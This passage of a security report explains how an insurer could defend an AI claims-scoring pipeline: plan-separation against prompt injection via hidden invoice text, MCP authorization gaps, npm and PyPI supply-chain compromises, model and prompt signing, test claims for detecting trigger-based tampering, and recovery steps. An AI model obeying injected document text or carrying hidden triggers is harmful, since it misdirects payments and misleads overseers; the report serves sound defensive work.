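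At the insurer, the plan might be to read the invoice, score the claim, and pay the registered garage if the score is below 0.7. A hidden sentence in the invoice couldn't add a second payment, because the plan was complete before any model read the invoice. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That is a much smaller loss than the warning caused, though the two results come from different models and benchmarks.

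Even with this design, an invented precedent in the documents could cause the second model to return a low fraud score, and the plan would then lead to a payment. The design also offers no protection if someone has altered the instructions from which the first model writes the plan. The insurer still needs the release store and payment limits to guard against an intruder in the prompt store.

### What official guidance covers

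Official advice supports most of these barriers, but it would also restrict what the insurer's assistant may do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and advise against giving them broad access to sensitive data. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions. A $480 payment with firm limits may count as low-risk. But the claims contain personal details, so a strict reading of the advice would rule out the assistant even if it never paid anyone.

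The general principle behind separate identities is that a system shouldn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the company's network, as NIST, the US standards institute, explains in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). This applies directly to the insurer's flat network. The publication predates MCP by four years, so a company has to work out for itself how to apply the principle to tool descriptions.

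The most specific rule for tool servers is in the Model Context Protocol's draft authorization rules, which require a server to check that each login token was issued for that server. A token stolen from the car parts lookup would then be useless at the payment tool. The same check would have stopped the made-up tokens that LiteLLM accepted (CVE-2026-59822).

But authorization is optional in MCP, so the rule protects only servers whose developers have chosen to use it. The NSA identifies several other matters that the protocol leaves open:

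| Barrier | What MCP leaves to developers, according to the NSA | What the insurer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities | Whether a session belongs to an identified user or program | A login for every application that calls a tool |
| Limited permissions | How to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts | Its own list of who may call each tool |
| Short-lived credentials | When tokens expire, and how to renew or cancel them | Expiry times and a way to cancel tokens |
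| Separation of services | How to isolate tasks and data from each other | Separate servers, or a sandbox for each |
| Approval of changes | Whether users must approve a server's new abilities | A second approval before production uses the change |

The missing permissions can matter even when a user has approved the connection. The NSA describes a tool server for GitHub that received general access to a user's account, including private and public code. A malicious or compromised tool could read private files and publish them in a public project. The approval prompt would offer no protection because the user had already permitted both actions.

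The NSA says companies can add most of its recommended protections with ordinary software, such as sandboxes and proxies that check requests before they reach a server. It also advises choosing actively maintained tool servers, because developers have abandoned many popular ones. Isolating an abandoned server can limit the damage from a new flaw, but the company may have to fix the flaw itself.

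## Checking integrity, detecting tampering and recovering

Isolation limits what an intruder can change, but the insurer still needs to detect any changes. Staff can compare files and text with an approved original, or send test claims through the pipeline and check the scores. The comparison finds any change to the content it covers, while the test claims reveal only changes that affect those claims' scores.

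### What a hash, a signature and a build record establish

Comparing hashes, or fingerprints, reveals any change to a file or text. If staff store a hash of the system prompt when they approve it, and the workflow recalculates the hash each time it loads the prompt, even a moved comma produces a mismatch. The comparison works only if an attacker can't also replace the stored hash.

A provenance signature links a hash to an identity. The producer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. On the Python Package Index, the identity linked to a package's hash can be a particular automated workflow on GitHub, according to PyPI's *Introduction*.

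A build record covers the step before that. It identifies the source code and the build system that turned it into a package, and the build system signs the record. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification for these records. It has three build levels, and the higher ones make a record harder to forge.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
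|---|---|---|
| Hash | The content is identical to what someone approved | Who produced it, and whether the approved version was harmless |
| Provenance signature | Someone with the producer's key signed exactly this content | Whether that person stole the key or is dishonest |
| Build record | Which source and build system produced the content | Whether the source was harmless, and whether it was the right source |

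None of these checks examines what the content does. SLSA's scope explicitly excludes code quality and producers who deliberately publish malicious software.

### Malicious packages with valid build records

In 2026, attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid build records on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. One of these packages was a tool server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* summarizes an analysis by the security company CloudSEK of the attack on dforge-mcp in September:

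1. The attacker gained the ability to change the project's main source code, possibly through an infected developer's computer.
2. They changed three lines so that any change to the code would start the release process.
3. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the process so that it could publish without supervision.
4. The project's real build system then built and signed the malicious version, which was the newest one available for about 36 minutes.

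The build record accurately listed the real project and the attacker's change, and the package would have passed npm's signature check. The malicious code ran when someone started the tool server, so installing the package alone did no harm.

The same weakness let a much larger attack spread in August, when an attacker took over the account behind keyv, a widely used storage library, and released malicious versions with valid records. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the malware reached more than 1,280 packages within hours because it stole publishing credentials from the build systems that installed it. Later that month, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid records.

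A valid record can also name the wrong source. npm used to identify a project's GitHub repository only by name, and a name can become available again after its owner renames or deletes the repository. Researchers at Bloom Security showed that a stranger could claim an abandoned name and publish new versions of someone else's package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) says nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. Comparing names might not have revealed the switch, because the attacker's repository would have the real project's old name. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number, and the attacker's would differ from the original's. npm now ties a publishing configuration to the repository's permanent identity after the configuration's first successful release, though GitHub didn't say whether this covers older configurations.

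Comparing names does catch cruder mistakes, such as the extra hyphen in the build record from LiteLLM's second hijack. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes a Python lock file that records which repository and workflow published each package. If a new version comes from a different publisher, or has no record when earlier versions had one, the difference appears in the lock file and a reviewer can investigate.

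A record that doesn't prevent an attack can still help responders investigate it. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders used such records to trace what an attacker had done to the Python package Ultralytics.

### Catching a package that differs from its public source

The March hijack of LiteLLM was different because the public source was clean and only the package on PyPI was malicious. The table compares the checks that would have protected a company from this attack and the one on dforge-mcp. Its entries are inferred from how each attack worked.

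| Check | LiteLLM in March: package differed from source | dforge-mcp: source was malicious too |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the download with the registry's own hash | No, the registry listed the malicious file's hash | No |
| Install only files whose hashes are in a lock file | Yes, unless someone had just updated it | Yes, with the same exception |
| Wait three days before installing a new version | Yes | Yes |
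| Require a build record from the usual workflow | Only if earlier versions had one | No |
| Compare the package with its public source | Yes | No |
| Review changes to the public source | No | Possibly |

Staff can compare a package with its source by downloading it without installing it, unpacking it and listing every file that differs from the public code for that version. In March, they would have found no matching release on GitHub, and the startup file in version 1.82.8 would have stood out. Some legitimate packages contain files generated by the build process, so a difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

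*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, recommends this comparison for critical packages. It also claims that publishing through Trusted Publishers "eliminates the attack vector entirely", which is too strong, as LiteLLM's second hijack showed. (Mozilla.ai offers a competitor to LiteLLM and uses the guide to promote it.)

Waiting before installing a new release takes less work than comparing every package. PyPI took less than four hours to block the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of telnyx, another package attacked in the same campaign. It therefore suggests waiting, for example, three days. The delay also holds back security fixes, so companies need a way to exempt them. It doesn't protect against malware that nobody discovers in time.

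A lock file should contain hashes as well as version numbers. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a new file to an old release on PyPI, so a company that had used the same version for years might still have received malicious code. An installer that checks hashes would have rejected the added file. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's Seth Larson, who says that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old and that no one is known to have abused the gap.

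### How widely developers sign packages and models

Most Python packages still have no build record. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation, its term for a signed statement about a package. Use has grown substantially since late 2024, when the feature was new and *PyPI now supports digital attestations* reported that 20 of the 360 top packages used it. Rejecting every package without a record would still make it hard for the insurer to install ordinary software, so a more practical rule is to reject a package whose record has disappeared.

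For models, the main effort comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, introduced a tool that can sign a model of any format or size. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF says Google's model site Kaggle has also integrated the method. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the tool alpha software, despite its version number.

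These signatures often don't cover the file people run, which may be a quantized version made by a third party. The third party can sign that version too, but the signature shows only who made it. To confirm that it came from the developer's weights, someone has to repeat the quantization and get an identical file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether an outsider could verify the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face from published information alone. Two contained no usable model file, and none of the other 198 recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. By their strict standard, an outsider could not verify any of them.

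The obstacle to reproducing quantized files is mainly poor documentation. In four repositories that published their inputs, Liu and Tsai at first failed to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also tried to detect tampering statistically, without an exact match, but their test missed a targeted change to the weights. An exact match proves only that nobody tampered with the quantization, so if the original weights are malicious, the reproduced file will be too.

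The insurer can avoid most of this problem because it fine-tunes and quantizes its own model, so it can record every setting and sign the result. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each transformation requires a new hash and signature, which takes time for a model that may exceed a terabyte. The signature should also cover the chat template, so that staff can compare the template in use with an approved copy.

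### Checking prompts and tool descriptions

No signing scheme for system prompts or tool descriptions seems to be widely used. The insurer can instead have the release program described under "Isolating the components" sign a list of hashes for everything in each release.

The workflow builder checks each item against this list before using it. It has to check tool descriptions again whenever the tool server sends a new list of tools. If the car parts server changes a description after approval, the hash no longer matches, and the builder disables the tool until an employee has read the new text. This stops a rug pull, but it doesn't help if the employee approves a harmful description.

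Old releases also have valid signatures, so each list needs a release number, and the builder has to reject any number lower than the latest. The latest number must be stored where an intruder can't edit it. An intruder who controls the builder can skip the check, so a separate machine should repeat it.

The retrieval index is harder to sign as a whole because it changes with every new document. The insurer can instead store a hash of each document when staff add it, then regularly compare the passages in the index with the originals. This would reveal passages that an intruder has added, edited or deleted directly in the index, but not a false document that arrived through the normal import process.

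### Test questions for the live pipeline

Hashes can't reveal an intruder who changes messages in the gateway's memory. To detect such changes, the insurer can regularly send past claims with known scores through the live pipeline, with the payment system set to reject the resulting payments. The test claims have to look like real ones and take the same route.

A change that affects every claim shows up quickly. Suppose an altered prompt lowers every score by 0.2, and scores for the same claim normally have a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score of 20 test claims then has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a drop of 0.2 is about nine standard deviations. The test claims need original scores well above 0.2, since a score near zero can't fall much further. A drop of 0.02 would be much harder to see, and the insurer would need about 225 test claims to make it three standard deviations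 of the average.

The test would also reveal the switch from version 7 of the fraud model to version 6. Version 7 catches 45 of 50 fraudulent claims and version 6 catches 30, so version 6 must miss at least a third of the claims version 7 catches. If the insurer tests 20 randomly chosen claims that version 7 catches, the chance that version 6 catches all of them is at most 0.03%.

Tampering with a trigger is much harder to find, because most test claims won't activate it. Suppose each test independently contains the trigger with probability p, and the tampering always shows when the trigger is present. The chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of detection is

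1 − (1 − p)^n

| Tests that contain the trigger | Chance of detection in 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 29,956 |

For a trigger that appears in one claim in 1,000, the insurer would need about 3,000 tests, or as many claims as it normally receives in three days. If the tampering worked only 39% of the time, as in the link test on Llama 3.2 1B, the insurer would need about 7,700.

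The formula assumes independent tests, so repeating the same claims doesn't help. If staff run a fixed set of 50 claims 60 times, they get 3,000 results but only 50 chances to include the trigger. The set has about a 5% chance of containing a one-in-1,000 trigger. If it doesn't contain the trigger, p is zero for every test, and the chance of detection is zero however often staff repeat them. An intruder who can read the test set can deliberately choose a trigger that isn't in it.

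Fixed questions are therefore best for detecting broad changes. For narrower ones, the insurer could test at least one claim from every garage it works with. This would find any trigger based only on a garage's name, as long as the tampering always worked, and would need far fewer tests than random sampling. It would still miss a trigger based on an unusual phrase, a future date or a combination of conditions.

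The insurer can also replay real claims through a clean copy of the pipeline and compare the scores. Nobody has to guess the trigger, because the claims the intruder wants to influence must contain it. If an altered template affects one garage's ten daily claims and the insurer replays a random 10% of all claims, it has a 65% chance of replaying at least one affected claim on the first day and a 96% chance within three days. The clean copy has to use separately stored, verified files, or it may contain the same tampering. It also has to read the original claims, because the gateway may have altered its own copies.

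### Logs and alarms

The log store is one of the seven components an intruder might reach, so the insurer needs a second copy of the most important log records outside the pipeline. The components should be able to add records to this copy but not read, change or delete them.

| Record to keep outside | Change that should raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| The final text that reached the model, and the hashes of its prompt, template and tool descriptions | A hash that isn't in the approved release |
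| Each request and answer, recorded by both the application and the model's machine | A difference between the two copies |
| Changes to model labels, routes, workflows and thresholds, with the account responsible | Any change without an approved release |
| Logins, new accounts and uses of each key | A new administrator, or a key used from an unfamiliar address |
| Programs started and outside addresses contacted by each component | A gateway that starts a command line or contacts an unapproved address |
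| Payments and changes to account numbers | An account number that differs from the one on file |

The second row would reveal a gateway that changes scores in transit. A gateway that translates between formats also causes harmless differences, so staff should compare only the score and the tool calls. These records contain customers' details and sometimes passwords, so few people should be able to read them. Storing only hashes would protect this information, but staff could then see only that a message had changed, not how.

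Microsoft recommends treating a combination of signals as stronger evidence than any single one. An administrator might have a good reason to start a command line on the gateway, but it is much more suspicious if the same program then reads the gateway's keys and contacts an unknown address. Other warning signs include changes to an application's start-up files, new scheduled jobs, new remote login keys and files made impossible to delete.

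An alarm can come early enough to prevent the worst damage. In the RAGFlow intrusion, the server contacted an address associated with security testing several days before the intruder ran any code. In the attack on dforge-mcp, the change to the release process came 14 minutes before the attacker could publish. Fourteen minutes is probably too little time for a person to respond, but an automatic rule could have blocked releases until someone approved the change.

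### The order of recovery

Once staff confirm an intrusion, the order of their response matters, because a sensible step taken too early can destroy evidence or expose new credentials:

1. **Cut access.** Stop automatic payments and disconnect the affected machines from the network, but leave them running.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the disks, memory, databases and logs, including the prompts and templates currently in use.
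3. **Replace credentials.** Cancel every key the intruder could have read, and create new ones on a clean machine.
4. **Rebuild.** Reinstall each component from verified sources, and give it the new keys only then.
5. **Compare every instruction and template** with the approved versions.
6. **Review the decisions** that the pipeline made while the intruder had access.

Malware found in July 2026 shows why staff should copy evidence before cancelling credentials. The Hacker News' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm Packages Deliver Multi-Stage Botnet Malware* (2026) describes a program that monitored a stolen token and deleted a directory if the owner cancelled it. A team that cancelled its tokens first could have lost files it needed for the investigation. The copying should still take minutes, not days, because a thief can use a stolen key from anywhere, even after staff disconnect the machine. If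 the insurer runs its components on rented cloud machines, it can usually copy a disk from outside without relying on the infected system.

Operators have to get a clean machine before issuing new keys, because an intruder may capture those too, as the hidden program in RAGFlow would have done.

Rebuilding from verified sources is safer than removing only what staff find. Besides the added login key, the intruder in Microsoft's LiteLLM case left programs that restarted themselves and files protected against deletion. If staff miss one of these, the intruder could get back in. The company's own package cache does not count as a verified source if it might still contain a malicious version.

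Choosing a clean backup is difficult because an intruder may have had access long before anyone noticed. Akamai reports that in March 2026, the group behind the first LiteLLM hijack used a token it had stolen three weeks earlier. The insurer should therefore choose a backup that predates the earliest time the intruder could have got in, not just the first suspicious event. If staff can't establish that date, they should rebuild from approved files whose hashes they can verify, even if they have a recent backup.

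Replacing software and keys doesn't repair altered content. Truong-Le and colleagues distinguish controls that remove or repair such content, for example by deleting poisoned documents, from those that cancel credentials and notify users. They also point out that an attack may take effect long after the attacker inserts it. If the insurer restores its old database without checking it, a false precedent could influence a claim months later. Staff need to check the prompts, workflow, routes, thresholds and approved model version, rebuild the index from original documents, and retest any model trained or released during the exposure.

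Finally, the insurer has to find the claims the tampering affected. Over three weeks, the pipeline would have processed 21,000 claims, too many for staff to reread. They can rerun the original claims through the rebuilt pipeline and examine those whose outcome changes. If the intruder had switched to version 6 for the whole period, the rerun would identify about 315 fraudulent claims that version 7 would have caught.

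Scores vary slightly between runs, so staff should score claims near the 0.7 threshold several times before treating a difference as evidence. They should also look for honest customers whose claims an altered model may have delayed or sent to an investigator. Rescoring won't reveal payments that an intruder redirected in the gateway, since the model's original decision may have been correct. To find those, staff have to compare the account number on every payment with the one on file for the garage before the intrusion.
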